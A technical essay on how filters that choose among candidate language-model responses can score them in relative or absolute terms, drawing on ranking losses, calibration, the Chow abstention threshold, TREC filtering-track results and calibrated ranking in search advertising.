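# Relative and Absolute Safety Judgments When Filters Choose Among Candidate Responses

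## What a comparison between responses can and cannot show

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt. Developers often generate several and use a filter, a second program, to choose which one the user will see. The filter may use a relative judgment of which response is better than the others, or an absolute judgment of whether a response meets a standard, regardless of the others. The kind of judgment makes little difference for most prompts, but it matters a great deal when none of the responses is acceptable.

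Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with the products under the sink, and the model produces four responses. All four recommend a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, but one also tells the user to open a window. A filter that ranks the four by safety correctly puts that one first and returns it, so the user still gets dangerous advice.

This is least-bad selection, which means choosing the top-ranked candidate when none is acceptable. The four responses are the candidate set, and the usual way to choose from such a set is best-of-N sampling, in which the system samples N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The scores come from a reward model, usually another language model trained on human comparisons between responses. Best-of-N always returns a response, because any set of scores has a highest value. A filter that can reject every candidate needs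 a threshold, which is the minimum score for release. It also needs the option of abstention, which means returning none of the candidates and falling back on a refusal or a human reviewer. It also helps if the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten responses with a score of 0.9 are safe.

Sampling more responses makes it less likely that all of them are unsafe, but does not rule it out. If each response is safe with probability p, independently of the rest, then all N are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N. With N = 4, that is about 6% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, it is still 19% with 16 samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the equivalent formula for correct answers. It notes that real samples are correlated, so extra attempts help less than the formula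 suggests, and not at all if every sample contains the same mistake. A safety filter presumably matters most for prompts with a low p.

### Three training losses

Whether a score can support an absolute judgment depends first on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes the main families of loss functions for search engines, where the candidates are documents and the prompt is a query. The same formulas apply to responses. Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and yᵢ is its label, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

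A pointwise loss compares each candidate's score with that candidate's own label. The common choice for yes-or-no labels is sigmoid cross-entropy:

L(pointwise) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(sᵢ))]

Each term in the loss contains one score and one label. If many annotators label the same response, the loss is smallest when σ(sᵢ) equals the share who called it safe.

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two candidates' scores. Most reward models use the one that follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired contests in which the preferred response w beats the other response l with probability σ(s_w − s_l):

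L(pairwise) = −ln σ(s_w − s_l)

A listwise loss takes in all the candidates for one prompt together. The standard example is softmax cross-entropy:

L(listwise) = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln [exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)]

The fraction in the brackets is the softmax. It gives each candidate a positive share, and the shares in a candidate set add up to 1.

The pairwise and listwise losses are shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose every score sᵢ for a prompt x becomes sᵢ + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends only on x. In the pairwise loss, c(x) cancels in the difference (s_w + c(x)) − (s_l + c(x)) = s_w − s_l. In the listwise loss, exp(sᵢ + c(x)) = exp(c(x)) · exp(sᵢ), and the factor exp(c(x)) cancels because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator. The total loss is an average over prompts and each prompt's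 term is unchanged, so the shift can differ between prompts, such as +5 for one and −300 for another. The pointwise loss is not shift-invariant, because σ(sᵢ + c(x)) differs from σ(sᵢ) whenever c(x) is not zero.

Qin, Yan and colleagues had already defined the property for search in *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They encountered it when trying to train one ranking model on the scores of another, because an arbitrary constant in those scores can outweigh the differences between documents. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of training language models on preferences, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences, so no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can distinguish them.

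Yan and colleagues also prove that no shift-invariant loss guarantees calibrated scores, meaning scores that some strictly increasing function f turns into the expected label. Adding 5 to all the scores that minimise such a loss gives another minimum, so f would have to turn both sᵢ and sᵢ + 5 into the same expected label, which a strictly increasing function cannot do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the weight on a Bradley–Terry training update as 1 − σ(s_w − s_l), which shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score, s_w, rises further above the other response's score, s_l. The update pushes s_w up and s_l down equally, so it does not push their average in either direction. According to Yan and colleagues, a ranking model's average score can drift without limit over a long training run.

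On the drain prompt, only the pointwise loss pushes all four scores down. If annotators label the four responses one by one, all four labels are 0. The listwise loss is then zero for any scores, and the pairwise loss has no pair in which one label is higher than the other, so neither ranking loss reflects that the whole set was bad. If annotators instead pick the better of two responses, they pick the one with the open window, and training raises its score relative to the other's.

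### Four responses, two sets of scores

For example, suppose prompt A has four candidate responses with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and prompt B has four with scores −3, −4, −5 and −6. Each score for B is 5 lower than its counterpart for A.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 1, 0, −1 | −3, −4, −5, −6 |
| Softmax over the four | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Sigmoid of each score | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.007, 0.002 |
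| Softmax with a reference item at zero | 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.006, 0.002 |
| Probability of "none" | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The softmax shares are identical for A and B, and so is every pairwise prediction. For both prompts, the top candidate is predicted to beat the runner-up with probability σ(1) = 0.73. But the sigmoid of the top score is 0.88 for A and 0.05 for B. If all eight responses are unsafe, the pointwise loss is 4.45 for A and 0.08 for B, so training with that loss would correct A's scores strongly and B's only slightly.

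The 0.88 is a probability of safety only if the scores came from training with a pointwise loss on safety labels. Applying the sigmoid to scores from a model trained on comparisons does not give such a probability. After Bradley–Terry training, the difference between A and B could come entirely from the two values of c(x) that the training run happened to produce.

### Adding a reference item

The last two rows of the table come from a small change to the softmax. A reference item is an imaginary candidate with its score fixed at zero, which marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Because exp(0) = 1, the formulas become:

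P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

P(none) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The probability of "none" is 0.08 for prompt A and 0.93 for prompt B. The probabilities are no longer shift-invariant, because adding a constant to the scores of the four real candidates leaves the score of "none" at zero.

In the version by Yan and colleagues, the reference item also has a label, y₀, which the developer chooses. They prove that shifting the scores away from the minimum now raises the loss, and that at the minimum y₀ exp(sᵢ) = yᵢ. A candidate therefore scores above zero exactly when its expected label exceeds y₀. A set in which every candidate is unsafe now affects training too, because with every yᵢ at 0 the loss reduces to y₀ ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)), which falls only when the scores fall. For a y₀ just above zero, adding the same item to a pairwise loss gives the ordinary pairwise loss plus sigmoid cross-entropy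 on each candidate. The sigmoid σ(sᵢ) equals σ(sᵢ − 0), the Bradley–Terry probability of beating an opponent whose score is always zero. An absolute judgment can therefore be seen as a comparison in which every candidate for every prompt meets the same opponent.

Economists who study how people choose among products reached the same algebra by a different route, and Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, adapt it to reward models. Their annotator sees several responses and may also reject all of them. Dividing the two formulas above gives

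sᵢ = ln P(i) − ln P(none)

so the score is the log-odds of choosing response i over rejecting everything. The other candidates have dropped out of the expression, which is what an absolute judgment requires.

P(none), the probability of "none", depends on the number of candidates as well as their scores. It is 0.95 with one candidate at −3 but 0.17 with a hundred, even though no response has improved, because a hundred small terms add up in the denominator. A filter that samples many responses should therefore test the top candidate's score against the line instead of relying on P(none).

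Rho and Lee let the rejection line, which sits at zero, vary with the prompt because they reason that people tolerate more in a creative task than in a factual one. That seems sensible for general quality. For safety, it means that zero reflects whatever standard the annotators applied to each prompt. A developer who wants the same standard for every prompt has to set it in the annotators' instructions, because the algebra does not impose one.

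### Ordering, a shared scale and a cut-off

A filter that picks one of several candidate responses, but can also reject them all, must rank the candidates for each prompt, place candidates from different prompts on one scale, and have a cut-off at the right point on that scale. A system can do one of these well and another poorly.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found evidence that ordering responses to a prompt is separable from scoring responses to different prompts on a shared scale. They tested reward models on a task where both matter, keeping the best 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts. They used human ratings of helpfulness, not safety, but the problem has the same structure. A pointwise squared-error loss on the responses to one prompt splits into the error in the differences between responses and the error in the prompt's average score. This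 split allowed them to train otherwise matched models in three ways: with the correct averages as targets, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and with the average term left out.

The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger model trained without averages ordered responses within a prompt best of the three, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3% for the model trained on correct averages. Yet the set it selected had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's, on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference is modest, but it had the same sign for every matched pair of training runs and at both model sizes. A developer who picked the reward model by its accuracy on same-prompt pairs, which the usual benchmarks measure, would have picked the one that selected the lower-rated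 set.

The same experiments also show how well a cut-off score carries over to new data. For each of six published reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. On the other half, these scores kept between 26% and 35%. On the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models, though part of that increase may be because the responses in HelpSteer2 are better. When the researchers instead set the cut-off to limit the share of low-rated responses, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. A cut-off can therefore work on a new dataset, but someone has to check it against labels from that dataset.

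Even perfectly calibrated probabilities do not contain their own cut-off, which depends on what mistakes cost. Let releasing a safe response be worth R(safe), releasing an unsafe one R(unsafe), and abstaining R(abstain). Releasing a response that is safe with probability p is the better choice when p · R(safe) + (1 − p) · R(unsafe) exceeds R(abstain), which happens above

p* = (R(abstain) − R(unsafe)) / (R(safe) − R(unsafe))

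*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which applies the formula to correct and incorrect answers, calls this the Chow threshold, after a result from 1970. If a safe release is worth 1, abstention 0 and an unsafe release −λ, then p* = λ/(λ + 1). A reference item at zero corresponds to λ = 1, which gives a cut-off of 0.5. If an unsafe release is nine times as bad as a safe one is good, the cut-off rises to 0.9, and even the top response to prompt A, at 0.88, should be withheld. On the score scale, this moves the cut-off from 0 to ln 9, about 2.2.

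Writing the threshold into a model's instructions does not reliably make the model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but did not keep to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a threshold of 10%, abstained on 47% of the questions.

### Whether preserving order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, do not regard the missing scale as a defect, because they argue that a reward model need only preserve order. They reason that developers use a reward model to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same ones. On this view, accurate comparison probabilities are unnecessary, and an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model. They claim that preserving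 order is enough for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits, which are problems where a system repeatedly chooses one action to suit its current situation.

This is right for best-of-N, since the highest-scoring response stays the highest under any increasing transformation of the scores. Sun and colleagues also used best-of-N to test their models. In more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models and existing reward models in place of human annotators, they sampled 500 responses per prompt and measured the quality of the one returned. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the preference labels were wrong.

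The claim is weaker for reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model itself. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best attainable model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(s/β), where s is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves this optimum unchanged. But doubling every score changes the optimum, even though it preserves the order of the responses. In experiments reported in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the reward model that ordered responses most accurately was not necessarily the one that improved the language model most, and scores with too little spread slowed training.

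When a filter can abstain, it must also decide whether any response is acceptable. The order condition that Sun and colleagues state applies to any two prompt–response pairs, even when the prompts differ, so a model that satisfied it would have a kind of shared scale across prompts. Any standard on the true reward would then match some cut-off on the learned score. Finding that cut-off takes examples that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, because the order alone does not determine it.

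Comparisons within a single prompt do not even put scores for different prompts on a shared scale, because they leave each prompt's shift, c(x), undetermined. In real reward models, these shifts vary less freely than they could. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found this in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* when they predicted average scores from prompts alone. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would help more, because each one relates two prompts' shifts. If enough comparisons link all the prompts, only one unknown constant remains instead of one per prompt. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved best-of-N results, most of all when the responses to one prompt were close in quality. They did not test whether a filter could use the resulting scores to decide when to return nothing.

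Their classifiers also show that a pointwise loss is not sufficient. Each response enters training separately, but its label records whether it won its comparison. The open-window response to the drain question beats each of its rivals, so its label is always 1. A classifier can learn those labels perfectly, with excellent calibration, and its score will then accurately predict which response an annotator would prefer.

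## Document filtering at TREC: setting a threshold when nothing may be relevant

Long before language models, search researchers had to deal with searches where no document was relevant. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), research groups test their search systems on the same documents and topics, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant. From the mid-1990s until 2002, TREC included a filtering track, an early large-scale test of systems that had to accept or reject each document.

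A filtering system starts with a topic that describes what a user wants to read, then receives documents one at a time, such as news stories in order of publication. It must deliver or withhold each document on arrival, so it can't compare that document with later ones. For some topics, no relevant document ever arrives, and the system should deliver nothing.

Adaptive filtering was the hardest version of the task. At TREC-7, in 1998, adaptive systems started with only the text of each topic and received a relevance label for a document only after delivering it. In the report on that year's track, which Voorhees and Harman published in *The Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* (1999), David Hull explains why ordinary search measures do not suit this task. Precision, the share of delivered documents that are relevant, is zero whether a system delivers one irrelevant document or a thousand,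 even though a thousand waste far more of the user's time.

### From a utility measure to a threshold

The track instead scored systems by linear utility, which adds a fixed credit for each relevant document delivered and subtracts a fixed penalty for each non-relevant one. TREC-7 used 3R − 2N and 4R − N, where R and N are the numbers of relevant and non-relevant documents delivered. The 2002 track used 2R − N (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002, *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*). A system that delivers nothing scores zero on all three measures.

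For each measure, the best threshold is the Chow threshold with abstention worth zero. Under 2R − N, delivering a document that is relevant with probability p changes the expected utility by 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so delivery is worthwhile when p is above 1/3. With a credit of a and a cost of b, the condition is

p > b / (a + b)

| Utility | Deliver when p is above |
|---|---|
| 4R − N | 0.2 |
| 2R − N | 0.33 |
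| 3R − 2N | 0.4 |
| R − 99N | 0.99 |

The track reports give the same thresholds for the three TREC measures. A safety filter scored by R − 99N gains one point for each safe response it releases and loses 99 for each unsafe one, so it should release a response only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe.

A large penalty for unsafe releases also makes errors in the estimated probability more harmful. Suppose a filter releases a response it estimates is 0.99 likely to be safe, when the true figure is 0.98. Under R − 99N, the expected change in score is 0.98 − 99 × 0.02 = −1, a loss equal to the gain from one safe release. At the 2R − N threshold, an error of one percentage point lowers the expected score by only 0.03. Checking probabilities this close to 1 also takes many labels. Even if 300 responses sampled near the threshold all prove safe, the true unsafe rate could still be almost 1%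 at the 95% confidence level.

If every document's probability is below the threshold, the system delivers none of them, so the rule needs no separate test for an empty set. The only difficult part is estimating p.

An earlier TREC measure also penalised systems for the relevant documents they withheld. The organisers dropped that penalty for TREC-7, partly because they could not easily estimate how many such documents there were. A safety filter's operator has a similar gap in the data if nobody labels the responses the filter withholds.

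### Worse than delivering nothing

Hull compared the TREC-7 systems with an imaginary one that delivered nothing for any topic. On 3R − 2N, most groups in adaptive filtering scored well below it. One run by the company CLARITECH came close, because in the last of the three years of news it stopped delivering documents for every topic whose score was negative up to then. On the more lenient 4R − N, several runs scored better than the imaginary system.

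The following year, systems again started with only a topic statement (Hull and Robertson, 1999, *The TREC-8 Filtering Track Final Report*). NIST's *TREC-8 Adaptive Filtering Results, LF1 Measure, Years 92-94* lists the scores of 19 runs on each of 50 topics. The scores fit the formula 3R − 2N, and every run's total over the 50 topics is below zero.

| | Total over 50 topics | Topic 379 (nothing relevant) |
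|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 5,556 | 0 |
| Delivering nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Best run | −69 | −2 |
| Second-best run | −100 | −16 |
| Worst run | −47,540 | −536 |

A perfect filter would have delivered 1,852 relevant documents. The best run apparently lost so little because it delivered few documents. On 32 topics it scored −2, the penalty for delivering one non-relevant document. The second-best run gained 241 points on 11 topics and lost 341 on 38 others, so it could find relevant documents but also delivered documents on topics where it should have delivered none. Twelve of the 50 topics had five relevant documents or fewer. For topic 379, which had none, two runs correctly delivered nothing and the other 17 lost between 2 and 658 points.

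Evaluators can mistake the best system in a comparison for a good one, just as they can mistake the response a best-of-N filter ranks highest for a safe one. One of Hull's measures ranked the systems on each topic and averaged the ranks. He points out that such scores are meaningful only relative to the other systems in the comparison. Ranking the TREC-8 runs by their total scores produces a winner, even though a system that delivered no documents would have scored higher.

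Labelled examples appear to have helped a great deal. In batch filtering, systems trained on a set of judged documents before the test began. NIST's *TREC-8 Batch Filtering Results, LF2 Measure* scores three such runs on a different utility measure. On topics 351 to 396, they gained 436, 452 and 855 of a possible 3,708 points. They were also better at returning nothing when nothing was relevant. Two of those topics had no relevant documents in the test period, and only one run delivered anything for either, losing 4 points.

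Robertson and Soboroff report that by 2002 most adaptive systems beat the empty baseline. But the task had become easier, because systems now started with three relevant examples per topic and the threshold was 1/3 instead of 0.4. Every topic also had at least nine relevant documents, so an empty result was never correct, and the improvement is no evidence that systems had become better at recognising topics with nothing relevant.

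The 2002 track also showed how much systems' scores depend on the labels. Assessors created half of its topics, and each of the others combined two categories that the news agency Reuters had given its stories. Systems did far worse on the combined categories. One suspected cause was that Reuters editors only had to assign one category to each story, so a story without the second label might still have belonged in that category.

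### Poor thresholds and poor rankings

A filtering system can lose points by ranking documents in the wrong order or by setting its threshold too high or too low. The track's measures did not separate these losses, but several results suggest that the threshold was the bigger problem in adaptive filtering.

At TREC-7, the best adaptive systems did little to improve their queries, which determine the ranking. A joint team from City University London, the University of Sheffield and Microsoft submitted one run that adjusted only its thresholds and was still highly competitive. Other groups did not tune their thresholds to the utility measures and scored badly on them, although their systems were often competitive on precision and recall. The University of Massachusetts chose what it thought was a conservative threshold, but its system delivered far too many documents in the first year.

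Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, varied both the threshold setting and the queries in a single system. The paper used medical abstracts from TREC-9 and measured utility as 2R − N, with a floor on the losses. The system set its initial threshold to deliver a target number of documents over the whole test period. Lowering the target from 500 to 30 raised the mean utility per topic from −2.37 to 10.75, and a stricter rule for adding words to the queries then raised it to 12.98. In this system, the threshold change therefore added about 13 points and the query change about 2. Topics had about 50 relevant documents on average, which made 500 a very poor target, so the 13 points show how much a bad threshold can lower utility, not how much a typical one did.

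Measuring utility in points gives more weight to topics with many relevant documents. Robertson divided each topic's utility by its maximum, so that an empty result scored 0 and a perfect one scored 1. On this scale, the average rose from −0.410 with a target of 500 documents to 0.034 with a target of one, so even the best setting was only slightly better than delivering nothing.

Ranking mattered more when the task was to deliver about 50 documents per topic, whatever their quality. Adapting the threshold raised precision from 0.251 to 0.268, and adapting the queries as well raised it to 0.288. Ranking also mattered in batch filtering, where systems had hundreds of judged documents. Hull notes that in earlier years the same systems led both batch filtering and the track's ranking task.

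### Fitting a threshold to the scores

A search engine's scores are usually not probabilities, so a system has to convert them before it can apply a threshold such as 1/3. Robertson used the formula

ln [p / (1 − p)] = β + γ · s / s(top)

where s is the document's score and s(top) is the average score of the top 1% of documents retrieved for the topic. The starting values of β and γ came from a logistic regression on labelled data from earlier TREC tests.

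Dividing by s(top) puts different topics on a similar scale, but the adjustment is relative, so the top documents for a topic have a ratio of about 1 or more even if none of them is relevant. The correction has to come from β, which the system re-estimated for each topic from the labels of delivered documents. It did not re-estimate γ, because those documents all had high scores and a slope fitted to them would be unreliable.

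A system that delivers nothing receives no labels, so Robertson's system could start below its final threshold. It might first deliver documents with a probability of relevance as low as 0.10, then raise the threshold one step for each relevant document it found. A safety filter should not release doubtful responses to users to learn from the results, but it could send some of them to human reviewers.

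Other systems modelled the scores of relevant and non-relevant documents as two separate distributions. Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among relevant documents, f₀(s) the density among non-relevant ones, and ρ the share of all documents that are relevant. By Bayes' rule,

p(s) = ρ f₁(s) / [ρ f₁(s) + (1 − ρ) f₀(s)]

This exceeds a threshold p* when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > [p* / (1 − p*)] · [(1 − ρ) / ρ]

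For 2R − N, p*/(1 − p*) is 1/2. If one document in a thousand is relevant (ρ = 0.001), the system should deliver only documents whose scores are at least about 500 times as common among relevant documents as among non-relevant ones. If one in 100,000 is relevant, the factor is about 50,000. When ρ is zero, no score is high enough. Changing ρ moves the threshold without changing the order of the documents, so a ranking alone cannot show that a topic has no relevant documents.

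Filtering systems commonly model the scores of relevant documents with a normal curve and the scores of the others with an exponential curve. At very high scores the normal curve falls faster than the exponential one, so the fitted probability of relevance starts to fall as the score rises. A filter that followed the model literally could reject the highest-scoring documents. The fit is also biased if it doesn't account for labels existing only for documents that passed earlier thresholds. *IRIT at TREC’2002* (2002) describes a system that used a linearised form of the two distributions and chose the threshold with the highest utility.

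### Cutting off a ranked list

When all the documents are available at once, a system can rank them and then decide how many to return from the top, which researchers call ranked-list truncation. Under 2R − N, each returned document with probability p of being relevant contributes 3p − 1 to the expected utility. For four documents with probabilities 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the contributions are 1.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.7, so it is best to return only the first two. If the highest probability is 0.3, every contribution is negative, so it is best to return nothing.

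More recent methods train neural networks to choose where to cut the list, based on the pattern of all the scores. One current use is deciding how many passages a language model should read before it answers a question. Some truncation methods can never return an empty list. For example, a rule that cuts at the largest gap between neighbouring scores always keeps at least one document, and it would cut in the same place if every score were 5 lower.

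### Graded relevance and nDCG

Many later TREC tracks replaced the yes-or-no label with grades. The Deep Learning track, which ran from 2019 to 2023, graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Grade 1 meant a passage was related to the query but did not answer it. The organisers still had to choose a cut-off for measures that need a yes-or-no label, and they counted passages as relevant from grade 2 upwards but whole documents from grade 1.

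The usual measure for graded results is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the grades in a list, with less weight for lower positions:

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i. Dividing DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which is at most 1. Each list below contains all the judged documents for its query.

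| | Grades in order | DCG | Best possible DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 3, 2, 0 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 1 |
| Query A, top two swapped | 2, 3, 0 | 3.89 | 4.26 | 0.91 |
| Query B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Query C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If these are passages graded on the Deep Learning scale, nothing in the list for query B answers the question. The list still has a perfect nDCG, higher than that of the swapped list for query A, which has two good answers at the top. Dividing by the best possible DCG removes the difference in overall quality between the queries, much as adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves a shift-invariant loss unchanged. Plain DCG keeps that difference, but extra documents with grade 0 don't lower the score, so a system isn't rewarded for stopping.

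For query C the formula gives 0/0. Test collections usually avoid this by leaving out queries for which assessors find nothing relevant. Software has to return some value, and conventions differ. XGBoost, a widely used library for training ranking models, scores a list with no relevant documents as 1 by default, and as 0 if the developer adds a minus sign to the name of the measure. In both cases, the order of the documents doesn't affect the score.

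### Credit for an empty result

Linear utility scores an empty result as zero, which is better than a negative score. But topics with many relevant documents dominate a simple average of these scores, so the TREC organisers rescaled them. How they rescaled them affected how much an empty result was worth.

At TREC-7, Hull used

scaled utility = [max(u, L) − L] / (u(max) − L)

where u is the system's utility on the topic, u(max) is the highest possible utility, and L is the utility of delivering so many non-relevant documents that the user gives up. If the user gives up after 25, L is −50 under 3R − 2N. On a topic with nothing relevant, u(max) is 0, so an empty result scores 50/50 = 1 and a single non-relevant document lowers the score to 0.96. On a topic with 20 relevant documents, u(max) is 60 and an empty result scores 50/110, or 0.45.

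The 2002 track divided each topic's utility by its maximum, raised anything below −0.5 to −0.5, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. An empty result then scores 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, on any topic with something relevant. On a topic with nothing relevant, the maximum is zero, so the division fails, as it does for nDCG. The floor also brings back the problem with precision. On a topic with ten relevant documents, a system that delivers only non-relevant documents scores 0 whether it delivers ten or a thousand. The track's other main measure, which combined precision with the share of relevant documents found, gave zero to every empty result, so a system tuned to it would have had no reason to return nothing. Robertson and Soboroff remark that a good classification method has to suit the measure it is meant to optimise.

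nDCG can also credit an empty result if every list ends with an imaginary document that marks the decision to stop. For a query with nothing relevant, this marker has a grade of 1 and every real document has a grade of 0. Returning nothing puts the marker in first place, for a score of 1. Returning one document pushes it down to second place, for a score of 0.63, and returning three pushes it down to fourth, for 0.43. The marker resembles the reference item in training, because it gives "none of these" a place in the ranking. For a query that does have relevant documents, the marker's grade must depend on how many of them the list already contains, or a system could earn full credit by stopping at once.

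## Ranking losses that keep an absolute scale

In search advertising, a ranking score also has to work as a probability. Advertisers usually pay only when someone clicks, so an ad's expected revenue is its bid multiplied by its chance of a click. Suppose ad A has a bid of $1 and a 4% chance of a click, while ad B has a bid of $3 and a 1% chance. Each showing of A is worth 4 cents and each showing of B is worth 3 cents, so the system should show A. If both scores drift up by 3 during training, the sigmoid turns them into probabilities of 46% and 17%. B then appears to be worth 51 cents and A 46 cents, so the system shows B instead.

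For this reason, advertising systems have mostly used pointwise losses, even though pairwise and listwise losses often rank better. Some companies have combined the two kinds to get the benefits of both. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) describes Twitter as an early example, which used a sigmoid loss with a pairwise loss to predict clicks in its timeline. A safety filter that can reject every candidate also needs a score that ranks the candidates and keeps an absolute scale.

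### Calibrating during training

Yan and colleagues, who work at Google, tested three ways to give a ranking model an absolute scale during training. The simplest is a weighted sum of two losses, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L(sum) = (1 − α) · L(pointwise) + α · L(listwise)

Another is a network with two outputs, one trained with each loss. The listwise loss then affects only the layers that the outputs share, and the finished system uses only the pointwise output. The last is the calibrated softmax, which adds the reference item and its label y₀ to the listwise loss:

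L(calibrated softmax) = −Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ + (y₀ + Σᵢ yᵢ) · ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The experiments used two public datasets. Web30K has 31,531 queries with about 119 documents per query, and Istella has 33,018 queries with about 316. If every grade above 0 counts as relevant, 49% of the documents in Web30K are relevant, but only 4% of those in Istella. The table gives nDCG for the top ten positions and the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, researchers group documents with similar predictions into bins, then average the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its share of relevant documents. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter function to the scores of an already trained model.

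| | Web30K nDCG@10 | Web30K ECE | Istella nDCG@10 | Istella ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (sigmoid) | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.018 |
| Softmax | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.596 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.024 |
| Weighted sum | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.021 |
| Two outputs | 0.495 | 0.127 | 0.662 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.501 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.023 |

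The calibrated softmax produced the best rankings, but it had the largest calibration error of the three new methods on both datasets, though only by a small margin on Istella. When the task was to predict grades from 0 to 4, it again had the largest error of the three on Web30K but the smallest on Istella.

On the same grade task, the ordinary softmax model, whose scores are unanchored, had a mean squared error of about 17 million on Istella, so its scores were typically off by about 4,000 on a scale from 0 to 4.

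Yan and colleagues also trained models on five months of data from Google's search ads. With the ordinary softmax, the average predicted click rate was 99.6% lower than the existing pointwise model's, and ranking quality was 1.8% lower. Platt scaling corrected the average prediction but could not restore the ranking. The weighted sum kept the average prediction unchanged and improved ranking quality by 0.9% over the pointwise model, so Google adopted it. The team did not test the calibrated softmax on the ads data.

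### Why the weighted sum conflicts with itself

Suppose two documents have true probabilities of relevance of 0.8 and 0.4. The sigmoid loss is smallest when σ(sᵢ) = Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the true probability for document i, so exp(sᵢ) equals the odds Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ). The odds here are 4 and 2/3, so the ratio of exp(s₁) to exp(s₂) is 6. The softmax loss is smallest when the softmax shares are proportional to the probabilities, which requires that ratio to be 2. No pair of scores minimizes both losses. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) identified this conflict in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*.

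With equal weights on the two losses, the combined loss is lowest when the predictions are 0.72 and 0.48. The softmax loss always reaches its minimum at a smaller gap between scores than the sigmoid loss does, so it pulls the predictions together. The predictions still sum to 1.2, because the softmax loss pushes some scores up as much as it pushes others down. A developer who compared only the average prediction with the average label would therefore miss the error.

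The conflict is small when all the probabilities are low. For click rates of 2% and 1%, the two losses require ratios of 2.02 and 2. The conflict is much larger when most candidates are good, as we hope a chatbot's responses are. If two responses are safe with probabilities 0.99 and 0.90, the required ratios are 11 and 1.1, and weighting the losses equally produces predictions of about 0.95 and 0.94. These predictions are almost the same, even though the second response is ten times as likely to be unsafe.

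Switching the labels so that 1 means unsafe nearly removes the problem. The probabilities become 0.01 and 0.10, and the two losses require ratios of 11 and 10, so the combined loss gives almost exactly the right predictions. The filter then releases the response with the lowest score if that score is low enough.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, argue that the sigmoid loss conflicts with the pairwise loss too, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the pairwise loss is smallest when σ(s₁ − s₂) equals the probability that only document 1 is relevant, which is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the example. But the loss ignores pairs with equal labels, so the probability should be taken only over pairs where exactly one document is relevant. The probability that only document 2 is relevant is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the loss is smallest when σ(s₁ − s₂)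 = 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 6/7. These are odds of 6 to 1, as the sigmoid loss requires.

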